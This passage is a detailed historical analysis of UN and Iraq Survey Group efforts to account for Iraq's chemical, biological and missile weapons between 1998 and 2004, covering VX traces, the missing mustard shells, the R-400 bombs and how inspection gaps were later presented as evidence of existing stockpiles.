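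Iraq explained the missing shells by saying that a vehicle loaded with ammunition had burnt during a transfer, and that an UNSCOM team had seen the traces in July 1998. A fire might well destroy the mustard, but it should leave hundreds of steel casings, and UNSCOM reported no evidence of the missing shells. In March 2003 Iraq told UNMOVIC that the discrepancy could have come from approximations in its accounting. That seems more likely than the fire, because the gap is about 4 per cent of a round number and similar in size to the counting errors that UNSCOM had accepted elsewhere.

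Iraq also argued, wrongly, that the shells no longer mattered because the mustard in them would have decayed long ago. In 1997 and 1998 inspectors recovered about a dozen filled shells at a former storage site, and tests in April 1998 found the mustard 94 to 97 per cent pure. UNMOVIC's later history of the programme reports that it was still up to 97 per cent pure in February 2003. The find showed that Iraq could mislay filled shells, which makes an innocent explanation for the other 550 more plausible. It also showed that any surviving shells would probably still work.

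The recovered shells held about 3.5 litres of mustard each. At that rate the missing ones would have held some 1,900 litres, or roughly two and a half tonnes, compared with the 295 tonnes that inspectors had seen Iraq destroy from bulk storage alone. UNSCOM still made the shells a priority, partly because a good explanation for them would have given it more confidence that the other losses Iraq claimed but could not document were real.

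### The air force document

On 18 July 1998, an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters had time for only a brief look at a document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s before Iraq took it back. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) records that Iraq first promised to go through the document with Butler on his next visit. When Butler came in early August, the deputy prime minister said that Iraq would never hand it over and demanded that Butler immediately report that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler refused, and on 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation on disarmament.

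According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. UNMOVIC eventually received a copy and put the difference at 6,526.

The count of weapons Iraq had left in 1991 depended on how many bombs it had dropped on Iranian troops in the 1980s. If Iraq had used 6,526 fewer bombs than it declared, it should have had 134,467 munitions in January 1991 instead of 127,941. Even if inspectors had found the wreckage of every declared munition, the extra bombs could still have been in a bunker. In its January 1999 report, UNSCOM wrote that the discrepancy "invalidates the starting point" of its accounting for the chemical weapons that remained in 1991.

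Combat use was also the largest entry in the account and among the hardest to check. Iraq said it had used about 101,000 filled munitions in combat, so a 1 per cent error would be about 1,000 munitions, nearly twice the number of missing mustard shells. Outsiders had tracked some of Iraq's missile launches, but nobody outside Iraq had counted its bombs and shells. UNSCOM had asked foreign suppliers how many empty munitions they had sold, but they did not say. UNSCOM had already reported in 1997 that it could not fully verify what Iraq had acquired and used before 1988.

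Iraq told UNMOVIC that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 and that it lacked data from three airbases, whose records had been destroyed when the bases were occupied in 1991. This at least fits the direction of the error, since missing records would make the recorded use too low. UNMOVIC was still reviewing the explanation in March 2003 and wanted to know the officer's name and whereabouts.

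If the explanation was true, Iraq did itself serious harm by withholding a document that it could have explained in an afternoon. It may also have wanted to protect the list for reasons unrelated to leftover bombs. Iraq regarded the command and use of chemical weapons in war as a matter of national security and refused to discuss parts of the subject with UNSCOM.

Any leftover bombs would probably have been in worse condition than the shells. According to UNMOVIC's history, Iraq had filled most of its munitions during the war with Iran for use within the same year. Agents corroded the steel of several types of bomb, which then leaked or built up pressure. In 1991 inspectors at one airfield found 160 mustard bombs, four of which had already burst.

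### VX: the declarations

Iraq said it had 412.5 tonnes of chemical agent in bulk storage in January 1991. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 411 tonnes. The other 1.5 tonnes were VX, which Iraq said it had poured onto the ground.

Iraq had changed its account of VX several times, as UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) sets out:

| Date | What Iraq declared |
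|---|---|
| April–July 1991 | Nothing about VX |
| August 1991 | Research only |
| March 1995 | 260 kg made in a laboratory |
| May 1995 | 1,250 kg |
| 1996 | 3.9 tonnes, in seven production batches |

The same document elsewhere gives 240 kg as the first admitted quantity and August 1995 as the date Iraq first admitted production. By either figure, the declared amount grew about fifteenfold, and UNSCOM said its own investigations had forced the changes.

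Iraq said it had made about 2.4 tonnes of VX in 1988 and the rest in 1990. It said the project had failed because the VX was impure and decayed within days or weeks. It also said it had never put VX into a weapon, apart from three bombs and one rocket filled for storage tests.

In February 1998 a team of international experts discussed this account with Iraqi specialists in Baghdad. The team found no credible technical reason for the failure, since Iraq had for years made other nerve agents by harder processes. It concluded that Iraq might have been able to produce 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before January 1991, though of uncertain quality. Like the anthrax figures, this was an estimate of capacity rather than actual output.

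Iraq cited its stock lists from December 1990 and January 1991, none of which includes VX, as evidence that it had none. UNMOVIC noticed that the lists also omit the VX Iraq admitted making in 1990, which makes them weak evidence. UNMOVIC also had a report from December 1990 on which Hussein Kamel had written an instruction to concentrate on producing VX. But it saw no sign of large-scale production in late 1988 or 1989, and it did not know whether anyone had carried out Kamel's instruction in the few weeks before the war.

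### What the soil could show

Iraq said it had discarded the VX from 1988 because it had decayed, and had discarded the remaining 1.5 tonnes in the summer of 1991. Iraq had also made or bought about 750 tonnes of precursors, the chemicals used to make VX. It said most of these had been destroyed, either in the bombing or secretly afterwards.

UNSCOM accounted for 153 of the 157 tonnes of one precursor that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. Iraq had declared 55 tonnes of another precursor. Samples from the dump site confirmed that this chemical had been there but did not show how much.

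In April 1997 inspectors took samples from production equipment and from the soil where Iraq said it had dumped VX. An American laboratory found VX breakdown products in both. Iraq accepted these results, which supported its account of where it had made and dumped VX. But traces in the soil can't show whether Iraq dumped 1.5 tonnes or 150 kg, because rain, spread and decay all change the concentration.

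The soil also contained a stabiliser, a chemical that slows the decay of VX. Iraq had said it used only two grams of stabiliser, for research. UNMOVIC later wrote that the stabiliser was spread so widely and deeply that there must have been far more. This is a stronger objection to Iraq's account than the missing quantities. If Iraq added stabiliser to its VX, it at least tried to solve the problem that supposedly made the project fail, though the stabiliser doesn't show that it succeeded.

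In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure how much VX it had dumped. UNMOVIC doubted that the margin of error would be acceptable. It also said the quantity mattered less than whether the VX made in 1990 had been pure and stable enough to store. If it had been, any that Iraq had kept might still be usable.

### The warhead fragments

By the spring of 1998, UNSCOM had recovered the remains of nearly all of the 45 special warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed. Iraq said that 25 had held biological agents and the other 20 a mixture of alcohols, which would become a nerve agent only when crews added a second ingredient before firing. UNSCOM turned to the remains that spring to test the claim about the 20.

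Iraq at first refused to let the samples leave the country but agreed in May. The samples went to a US Army laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland. In June the laboratory reported finding breakdown products of VX, along with the stabiliser, on some of the fragments (11, according to Inter Press Service, 1998).

Butler gave Iraq the results in mid-June. In July, at Iraq's request, international experts went to Baghdad to discuss them and judged them valid. UNSCOM's accounts of the Iraqi response differ. In its report of early October, UNSCOM wrote that Iraq did not challenge the analysis but insisted that it had never put VX into weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), Iraq said it could not accept the results.

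Iraq publicly rejected the results from a US military laboratory, which it considered biased, and accused Washington of manufacturing the data. The *Factual Report* adds the technical argument that Iraq had never made VX stable enough to load into any munition, which was the claim UNSCOM was trying to test.

UNSCOM took more samples in June and July, this time for three laboratories. A British minister told Parliament that French and Swiss experts were on the team that collected samples on 14 July (Hansard (1998)). Most of these samples came from fragments that nobody had tested before:

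| Laboratory | Samples | Nerve agent products | Decontaminant products |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, first round | 46 fragments from the 45 warheads | VX products on some | None |
| American, second round | 43 fragments from the 20 "alcohol" warheads | None | In five samples |
| French | 40 fragments from the same 20 | One sample, from VX or another nerve agent | Found |
| Swiss | 40 fragments from the same 20 | None | Found |

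The last column refers to breakdown products of a compound used to clean up chemical agents. Many of the later samples also contained compounds that none of the laboratories could identify, and the first American set had none of these either.

On 22 and 23 October, 21 experts from seven countries, including China and Russia, met in New York with UNSCOM's staff to discuss the results. They disagreed about the French sample. The French experts said the chemical they had found could also come from other substances, such as detergents. The Americans said they knew of no commercial product containing a compound that could produce it. The French laboratory had also re-examined two samples in which it had earlier reported related compounds, and could not confirm those findings.

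The decontaminant caused a similar disagreement. The French experts suggested that Iraq might have used it to destroy biological agents. Others replied that Iraq had declared different chemicals for that purpose, and that the fragments came from the place where Iraq said it had buried the chemical warheads. If biological warheads had been buried there too, Iraq's account of the biological warheads was also wrong.

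The experts nevertheless adopted their report unanimously. They called all the data from the three laboratories "conclusive and valid". They wrote that the presence of VX breakdown products "conflicts with Iraq's declarations" that the warheads had never held chemical agents. They added that the decontaminant did not fit the claim that the containers had held only alcohols. They said the differences between the April samples and the later ones had "no obvious explanation", and recommended that UNSCOM ask Iraq to explain the history of the fragments and the chemicals on them.

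Each side could find support in these results. Tariq Aziz had already claimed that the later tests vindicated Iraq, while a Pentagon spokesman said in September that the United States stood by its finding (US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998)). After the October report, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal*, which went further than the experts had, although the article said that only the American laboratory had found definitive evidence of VX.

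### From a trace to a loaded warhead

VX decays, so laboratories looked for the compounds it leaves behind. Science advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare this work to reconstructing a broken vase from its fragments. Some compounds are distinctive, but others could come from several sources. The first American samples pointed to VX in particular, and the stabiliser supported that reading. The French compound could have come from VX, from sarin-type agents or possibly from something harmless.

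The later results do not show that the first ones were wrong, because the laboratories tested different fragments. But the difference is hard to explain by chance. If about a quarter of all the fragments had VX traces, as in the first set, the probability that all 43 in the second American set would be clean is below one in 100,000. That figure is too low, because fragments of the same warhead are likely to resemble each other. But even if each of the 20 warheads counts as a single draw, the probability is below one in 200.

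Chance therefore probably does not explain the difference between the two sets of samples. The first samples came from the remains of all 45 warheads and the later ones from only 20, so the contaminated pieces may have belonged to warheads that the later rounds missed. Someone may have cleaned the remaining fragments between April and July, which would be consistent with the decontaminant, though the experts did not allege it. Or VX may have got onto the first samples after inspectors collected them. The American laboratory reviewed its work and reported no contamination or other mistakes, but that review could not cover what happened before the samples arrived.

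Iraq argued for this last possibility in July 1999, when a team of experts closed UNSCOM's laboratory in Baghdad and destroyed a small quantity of VX there. UNSCOM said it had kept the VX to calibrate equipment, according to Reuters. Iraq said that destroying the VX had also destroyed the proof that inspectors had contaminated the warheads. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Russian officials had hinted that they suspected the same. The VX in the laboratory made contamination possible, but it was not evidence that anyone had tampered with the samples.

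Better procedures could have narrowed the dispute. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) describes the rules the commission adopted in response. At least two outside laboratories had to analyse each sample independently. Iraq received one portion, and UNMOVIC kept another as a reference. If UNSCOM had followed these rules in April 1998, the French and Swiss laboratories could have tested the same 11 fragments as the Americans, and their results would have directly confirmed or contradicted the finding.

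If the American result was right, it showed only that VX or its remains had been on pieces of the warheads. In June 1998 Butler had told the Security Council that the tests had uncovered evidence that Iraq "put VX and VX stabiliser into the warheads", in the words of the British minister who reported it to Parliament (Hansard (1998)). That is a natural inference, since warheads do not normally touch nerve agent by accident. But the traces could not show how much VX Iraq had made, or whether it had filled a few warheads for a trial or armed part of its missile force. The Iraq Survey Group later also found Iraq's account of its VX work inadequate.

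The finding still affected the material balance, because UNSCOM was no longer sure how many special warheads Iraq had had. If Iraq had made VX warheads without declaring them, its list of 45 might be incomplete. UNSCOM said it had to settle this before it could decide whether the remains it had dug up accounted for every warhead. But the warheads with VX traces were already in pieces, so the traces were not direct evidence that any other warhead, or any VX, still existed in 1998.

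## 1999 to 2003: from open gaps to a list of tasks

By the time the VX results came in, UNSCOM had more open questions about Iraq than it could pursue, and it had begun to rank them. Its last disarmament report (UNSCOM, 1999) has a separate part on the "priority issues", which covered weapons and the means of making them but not weapons research or Iraq's purchasing networks. According to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), settling the priority issues would have considerably raised UNSCOM's confidence in the rest of its verification. If Iraq failed to settle them, the questions UNSCOM had set aside would probably matter more.

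The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. During that time they could not dig or take samples there, so work on the gaps shifted mostly to deciding how to describe them and what evidence would close them.

### The Amorim panel

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up three panels on Iraq, all under Brazil's ambassador to the UN, Celso Amorim. The disarmament panel had 20 members, of whom 14 came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Most of them were thus reviewing the work of their own organisations. They set out what the inspectors had achieved and what was still open:

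| | Destroyed or accounted for | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported missiles; 14 operational launchers; 73–75 of 75 special warheads | 50 conventional warheads; propellant; seven home-made missiles; combustion chambers |
| Chemical | Over 88,000 munitions; over 600 tonnes of agent; some 4,000 tonnes of precursors | Bombs used in the 1980s; 550 mustard shells; 500 R-400 bombs; VX; production equipment |
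| Biological | The Al Hakam plant; about 60 pieces of equipment from other sites; 22 tonnes of growth media | Iraq's declaration as a whole |
| Nuclear | All weapon-usable material, removed by February 1994 | Some technical documents; foreign help; proof that Iraq had abandoned the programme |

The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". It also referred to a possible "point of impasse", because investigations had been yielding less in recent years. The panel's list of achievements was generous in places. It included UNSCOM's comparison of weights for the melted engine parts, although only 24 of the 91 ingots had shown any sign of such parts.

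On the remaining gaps, the panel repeated the inspectors' earlier position that some uncertainty is inevitable when trying to prove that a whole country contains none of something easy to hide, and that how much to accept is "a policy judgement". The uncertainty left after all practicable checks is usually called residual uncertainty. On this view, inspectors should report how large the gaps are and how hard they have looked, and the Council should decide whether to accept the result. The panel proposed no threshold, and by 1999 the Council's members were far from agreeing on one.

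It did propose a way to make the uncertainty easier to accept. UNSCOM had used separate teams to look for old weapons and to monitor factories and laboratories to check that Iraq was not making new ones. It had designed the monitoring assuming Iraq would by then have disclosed everything, so the monitors did not search for hidden weapons.

The panel recommended merging the two into "reinforced" monitoring, which would assume the opposite, that Iraq had the knowledge to use any material it had kept or could obtain. Inspectors would identify the steps a revived programme would have to take and watch for them. They would visit military sites regularly and could still investigate the past when needed. The more of the old questions Iraq left unresolved, the more intrusive the monitoring would be.

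Monitoring suits some gaps better than others. If half a tonne of yeast extract is missing, Iraq still needs fermenters to grow anthrax with it, and inspectors can watch fermenters. A shell already filled with mustard agent needs no further production, so monitoring factories would never reveal it. For finished weapons, the panel's scheme still depended on searches, documents and witnesses, as UNSCOM's had.

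Amorim told the Council that merging the two tasks was both possible and desirable from a technical point of view (United Nations, 1999). According to the Acronym Institute, the US State Department also welcomed the report, but for acknowledging that disarmament issues remained. The panel conceded that no system would work unless Iraq let the inspectors in, and left that problem to the Council.

### "Clearly defined and precise"

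On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and included the reinforced monitoring the panel had proposed. China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members, abstained. The resolution required UNMOVIC to identify the "key remaining disarmament tasks", and Iraq's obligations under each had to be "clearly defined and precise".

UNMOVIC believed that the Council had included these words to protect Iraq against any "moving of the goalposts", meaning demands for more evidence after Iraq had supplied what inspectors first asked for. Iraq and UNSCOM had argued over this in 1998. Reinforced monitoring offered a way to avoid this dispute, because inspectors could commit to a fixed list of old tasks if they would stay in the country afterwards and could follow up anything the list had missed.

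Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA until 1997, became head of UNMOVIC in January 2000. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that the UN now employed the inspectors itself, instead of borrowing nearly all of them from governments. But Iraq kept the inspectors out until the autumn of 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of all its programmes. It also gave inspectors the right to interview people in private, inside or outside Iraq. Inspections resumed on 27 November.

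Resolution 1284 required the inspectors to define the tasks before Iraq carried them out, but resolution 1441 required Iraq to declare everything at once, before it had any such list. On 7 December Iraq delivered more than 12,000 pages. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the biological part was essentially the September 1997 declaration rearranged, and the chemical and missile parts were based on those of 1996. The declaration contained a good deal of new information about recent missile projects but little about the old weapons, so every issue from 1999 remained open.

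### A hundred issues in 29 clusters

UNMOVIC completed its document on unresolved issues on 6 March 2003, twelve days before the inspectors left. Its staff had started from UNSCOM's last report and the Amorim report, gone back to the archives behind both, and added what they had since learned from suppliers, governments and new inspections. They described about 100 issues in an internal paper, then grouped them into 29 clusters under missiles, munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

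Each cluster gives the background (including Iraq's statements), UNSCOM's findings, UNMOVIC's assessment, and a list of actions that Iraq could take. UNMOVIC explained that most issues were open because convincing evidence was lacking, and only a few because evidence conflicted with Iraq's account. That difference matters to anyone judging whether Iraq was hiding something, but the document's title, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, covers both kinds of issue.

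UNMOVIC admitted that it is easier to describe an issue precisely than to define every way of resolving it, and its lists of actions show this. Some requests are exact, such as the one for the minutes of the high-level committee that, by Iraq's account, was formed on 30 June 1991 to discuss keeping banned weapons. In others, UNMOVIC asked for "credible evidence" or "further explanation" without indicating how much would be enough. Several lists begin with a request that Iraq present any weapons it still had, which a government with no weapons could answer only by repeating that it had none.

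This was not yet the list that resolution 1284 required, because UNMOVIC still had to choose the key tasks from the 29 clusters. The IAEA sent the Council its own work programme, with the remaining nuclear tasks, on 20 March, the day after the invasion began. By then, more than three years had passed since the resolution promised Iraq precise tasks. For most of that time Iraq had refused to admit the inspectors who were to define them, and it never had a chance to work through a finished list.

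### The R-400 bombs

The cluster on the R-400 bomb shows how the method worked. Iraq designed the R-400 for low-flying aircraft, with a parachute in the tail to slow its fall. Iraq said it had first ordered 1,000 bomb bodies for chemical weapons, then another 200 for biological agents in August 1990. Most of the biological bombs had an epoxy coating inside and a black stripe outside. By Iraq's account, workers at Al Hakam filled 157 bombs and marked each with a letter for botulinum toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin. Iraq said it had sent these bombs to two sites and destroyed them all at one of the sites, the Al Azzizziyah firing range, in the summer of 1991.

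UNSCOM could not establish how many R-400s of all kinds Iraq had made. Iraq declared 1,200 in 1992 and 1,550 after it admitted to the biological programme in 1995. UNMOVIC estimated that UNSCOM had left 300 to 350 or more unaccounted for, while the Amorim panel had mentioned 500. UNSCOM had dug at the firing range in 1997 and found three intact bombs and pieces of about 20 others, but stopped because of the risk from unexploded munitions. A photograph also showed biological R-400s at Al Walid air base in October 1991. Iraq had never listed that base as a storage site, and by its account the bombs no longer existed by then.

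In February 2003 Iraq started digging at the range again, this time with UNMOVIC watching. On 25 February it reported two complete bombs and the remains of 118 more. UNMOVIC's count was lower. By 3 March it had recorded eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 other fragments, and the work was still going on ten days later. The final figures appear in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which took them from UNMOVIC's report of May 2003:

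| | Biological R-400 bombs |
|---|---|
| Declared by Iraq | 157 |
| Counted in UNSCOM's excavation, 1997 | 24 |
| Counted in the excavation of February–March 2003 | 104 |
| **Not found** | **29** |

UNSCOM's last report had credited Iraq with the remains of up to 60 bombs, so the starting figure of 24 is open to doubt. If 24 is correct, the new excavation reduced the number of bombs unaccounted for from 133 to 29 in about a month. Most of the missing bombs had apparently been lying for twelve years where Iraq said it had destroyed them.

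Some of the 128 base plates could have come from bombs that never held a biological agent. Each bomb has one base plate, as each Scud has one engine, but for the bombs the inspectors had no list of serial numbers to check their finds against. Lieutenant-General al-Saadi had told UNSCOM that Iraq's inventory of R-400s, with their serial numbers, had been destroyed. The base plates of chemical and biological R-400s are also identical, and may be the same as those of the ordinary imported bomb on which Iraq modelled the R-400.

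The stripes and epoxy coating on some fragments suggest that at least part of the count was genuine. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) reports that samples from two of the intact bombs contained traces of anthrax DNA and of the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) describes later genetic tests, which showed that the strain was the one Iraq had declared and was indistinguishable from the strain in the soil at Al Hakam, where Iraq said it had dumped its bulk agent. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had destroyed some of its biological weapons and agents at the places it named, but that nobody could fully establish how many weapons or how much agent.

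Finding all 157 would not have closed the cluster either. That figure came from Iraq, and UNMOVIC thought that the order for 200 biological bombs might not have been the only one. In early March, during the digging, it had written that the results were unlikely to resolve the issue. It also wanted proof that production had stopped after September 1990, an explanation of the markings, and the reason the bombs at Al Walid were there.

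In May UNMOVIC reported that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the long list of unresolved issues. This was correct, but a list that marks each issue only as open or closed does not show a gap shrinking from 133 to 29. It also does not show how much a gap matters. Someone who read only that 150 germ bombs were missing would not have known that the bomb, the R-400, was poorly suited to biological agents. According to UNMOVIC's assessment, its thick walls and small explosive charge would have scattered most of the liquid in drops too large to inhale.

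### Why the nuclear account was different

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*, from April 2003, stated that no nuclear disarmament issues had remained unresolved as of December 1998. Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme as determinedly as its biological one.

Part of the explanation is physical. Iraq had never managed to build a nuclear weapon, so it had no finished weapons to account for. Any weapon would have needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable material it knew of by early 1994. The rest of the known uranium stayed in Iraq under IAEA seal. When inspectors returned in December 2002, they counted the containers, checked the tags, weighed the material and measured its enrichment, and found no discrepancies. Uranium remains after it is burned or blown up, and work with nuclear material tends to leave traces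 that instruments can detect from far away. The IAEA's survey of Iraq's rivers in December 2002 was sensitive enough to pick up isotopes from permitted medical use. Making anthrax, by contrast, requires only equipment and ingredients that a vaccine factory may already own.

But the IAEA also applied a different standard. It asked whether it had a coherent picture of the programme and whether Iraq could still make weapon material. The agency still had questions about Iraq's weapon designs, its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the foreign help it had received. One uranium plant also had an unexplained loss of material, which the agency reduced after talks with Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The agency did not treat any of this as unfinished disarmament. Once it was satisfied on both points, it designed its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq knew more than it had admitted. The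 Amorim panel later recommended a similar approach for the other weapons.

If UNSCOM had asked the same questions about imported missiles, it might have closed that account in late 1997, with two missiles missing. It could hardly have closed the biological weapons account, because it never had a coherent picture of that programme. The clean nuclear account and the long list of other issues therefore can't be compared directly as measures of Iraq's honesty.

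### From "unaccounted for" to "has"

On 19 December 2002, the day Blix gave the Council his first assessment of Iraq's declaration, Reuters listed items missing from it. As Ridolfo relayed it for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, the list included two Scuds, 150 aerial bombs that had once held biological agents, 200 tons of chemicals for making VX, and 50 mustard shells, presumably a slip for 550. These gaps were familiar from the accounts of the 1990s, and it was fair to call the items missing from the declaration.

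President Bush went further in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. He told Congress that Iraq had once had more than 30,000 munitions capable of delivering chemical agents, that inspectors had recently found 16, and that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for "the remaining 29,984". Subtracting 16 from a rough estimate made the result look like an exact count. The gaps UNSCOM had listed for the stock of January 1991 add up to about 18,500 munitions, nearly all of them empty, or about 25,000 if the bombs from the air force document are included. The 16 were empty rocket warheads. Iraq said it had overlooked the first 12 since 1991, and UNMOVIC thought the finds might show that Iraq had no complete inventory of such warheads.

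Bush still spoke mostly about what Iraq had failed to prove. A week later, on 5 February, Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had never accounted for the 550 mustard shells, 30,000 empty munitions and the roughly 6,500 bombs in the air force document. He then gave what he called a conservative estimate, that Iraq "today" had a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. He was using an entry about the 1980s that inspectors could not verify to support a claim about a stockpile in 2003. That inference holds only if the weapons had existed, Iraq had not used or destroyed them, and their contents were still usable. The accounts established none of these things for the bombs.

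Powell based his case on intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and defectors' reports as well as the gaps. Several governments had passed similar material to UNMOVIC. Inspectors checked what they could, including reports of underground laboratories, one supposedly at a Baghdad hospital. They used ground-penetrating radar in some cases and found no underground laboratories of interest. By March they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no significant banned weapons apart from the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared and that exceeded the permitted range of 150 km.

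Governments had no large gap to cite in Iraq's nuclear accounts, so they had to point to something new, which the IAEA could test. Some of them gave the agency documents about a sale of uranium from Niger, and it established that these were forgeries. It also investigated the aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, and found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything but rockets. No similar test could refute the claim that 550 shells were missing, because the claim was true. Inspectors could only have resolved it by finding the shells or their remains, and if another search had found nothing, the shells would still have been unaccounted for.

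Blix distinguished between weapons that were unaccounted for and weapons that existed, though not always clearly enough to stop others from conflating the two. In January he had told the Council that the bombs in the air force document would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, which UNMOVIC had to assume was unaccounted for. On 14 February, in *Report by Hans Blix*, he said that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, "only a small number of empty chemical munitions", but that many banned items were not accounted for. He warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but added that they might. Three weeks later, an UNMOVIC document was less cautious about anthrax and presumed that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction.

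Blix stated the rule most plainly on 5 June 2003, after the invasion, when he told the Security Council that a gap in the accounts was not enough to conclude that the missing items existed (Blix, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003). UN News reported that he also warned against the opposite mistake, concluding that programmes had ended where Iraq had not accounted for them (*Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

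Blix pointed out that nearly all the weapons UNSCOM had seen destroyed were ones Iraq had declared, and that the destruction had happened before 1994. Neither commission had made a significant find in the many years since. This could mean that Iraq had destroyed the rest or that it had hidden them well. Each failed search makes a large hidden stock somewhat less likely, but how much less depends on how good the searches were.

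In February 2003 Iraq finally handed over lists of the people who had taken part in the secret destruction of 1991. UNMOVIC interviewed only a handful of them before it left, and Blix thought that fear of the regime made anything such witnesses told inspectors doubtful. By June the regime was gone, and he expected that people who knew what had happened could now talk freely.

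## 2003 to 2004: what the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, investigators could open any building in Iraq, read the regime's files and question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. The US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence gave this work to the Iraq Survey Group. It ran from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*, and started with about 1,400 American, British and Australian staff, far more than UNMOVIC ever had in the country.

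The Iraq Survey Group's first head, David Kay, had led the IAEA team whose photographs alarmed Baghdad in June 1991. He gave Congress an interim report in October 2003. According to the Acronym Institute, he had found remnants of weapons programmes, including a secret network of laboratories with equipment suited to chemical and biological research, but no weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* adds that scientists told Kay's team Iraq had secretly kept the ability to make Scud propellant until at least the end of 2001. openDemocracy's *The Iraq weapons report* observed that both sides of the political argument were searching the findings for support. Kay resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that almost everyone, himself included, had been wrong.

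Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, took over the Iraq Survey Group and completed its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* on 30 September 2004. The report concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not gone back to making them. The laboratories belonged to Iraq's intelligence service and had worked on poisons for assassinations. The group found no evidence that they served a military programme.

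### How much the group could search

The group's search for chemical shells was much less thorough than the group's size suggests. Iraq had more than 10,000 weapons caches and, by the group's estimate, at least 600,000 tons of munitions. The group's experts fully evaluated less than 0.25 per cent of the caches. They saw more at the depots where coalition troops collected captured ammunition, but still reviewed only about a tenth of the total tonnage.

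The Iraq Survey Group chose its targets from pre-war intelligence. One list of 104 ammunition sites around Baghdad was narrowed to 26, and then to eight that the teams visited. Another list covered 11 depots where analysts had seen what looked like chemical weapons being moved in 2002. The group studied the most suspicious depot, at Musayyib, in detail and found an innocent explanation for the activity. Looters or explosions had already wrecked most of the other depots.

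If the group had searched a tenth of the munitions at random, it would have had about a one in ten chance of finding a single hidden pile. If Iraq had instead spread chemical rounds over twenty depots, as an army that meant to use them might have done, the chance of finding some would have been nearly nine in ten. So the search was fairly good evidence against a stockpile ready for war, but it could easily have missed a single buried lorry-load.

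By mid-September 2004, coalition troops had destroyed 243,045 tons of captured munitions. The Iraq Survey Group's experts had checked only a fraction of what the troops collected, but the group was confident that the destroyed munitions included no chemical rounds, because nobody had reported a release of chemical agent.

Witnesses supplied some of the missing evidence. About 200 scientists had worked on chemical weapons, about 60 in key positions. The group interviewed nearly 30 of these 60, and none admitted to such work after 1991 or knew of anyone who had done it. Many of the officials it questioned were prisoners, who had reasons to deny wrongdoing and perhaps to say what their captors wanted to hear. UNMOVIC (2004) pointed out that UN inspectors had already interviewed many of the same people, and that the group's report named only some of them and gave no record of their main statements.

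The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* describes the best evidence that the weapons were gone, a letter from August 1995. Just after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, General Hossam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay listing the secrets Kamel might reveal. The list included the filling of biological weapons and the production of agent at the Daura vaccine factory. Amin also wrote that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in 1990 as it had told the UN, and he mentioned no surviving weapons.

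Amin had no obvious reason to mislead Qusay, and a hidden stock of missiles or nerve agent would have belonged at the top of such a list. He may not have known about everything, but UNSCOM never had a comparable document.

### The disputed items

The group reached very different degrees of certainty on the items that inspectors had left open in March 2003:

| | Iraq's account | Inspectors' doubt in 2003 | What the group concluded | How firmly |
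|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported missiles | All 819 used or destroyed | Two missing; 14 firings poorly documented | None kept after 1991 | Fairly firm, though two remain untraced |
| Chemical munitions | Hidden stock destroyed in 1991 | About 16,000 unverified, nearly all empty; some 6,500 bombs perhaps never used in the 1980s | Hidden stock destroyed in 1991; none made later | Firm that no large stock survived; weak on numbers |
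| VX | 1.5 tonnes dumped; never used in a weapon | Quantity, quality and traces on warheads | Dumped as declared, but Iraq had used three VX bombs in 1988 | Weak; little new evidence |
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres made; leftovers destroyed at Al Hakam | About 10,000 litres might remain | Thousands of litres more probably made; very small chance that any survived | No proof of complete destruction |
| Biological bombs | 157 filled, all destroyed | 29 not found | At least 132 destroyed | Fairly firm, but the original total is uncertain |
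| Mustard shells | 550 lost soon after the war | No remains or records | Unresolved | Witnesses contradicted each other |

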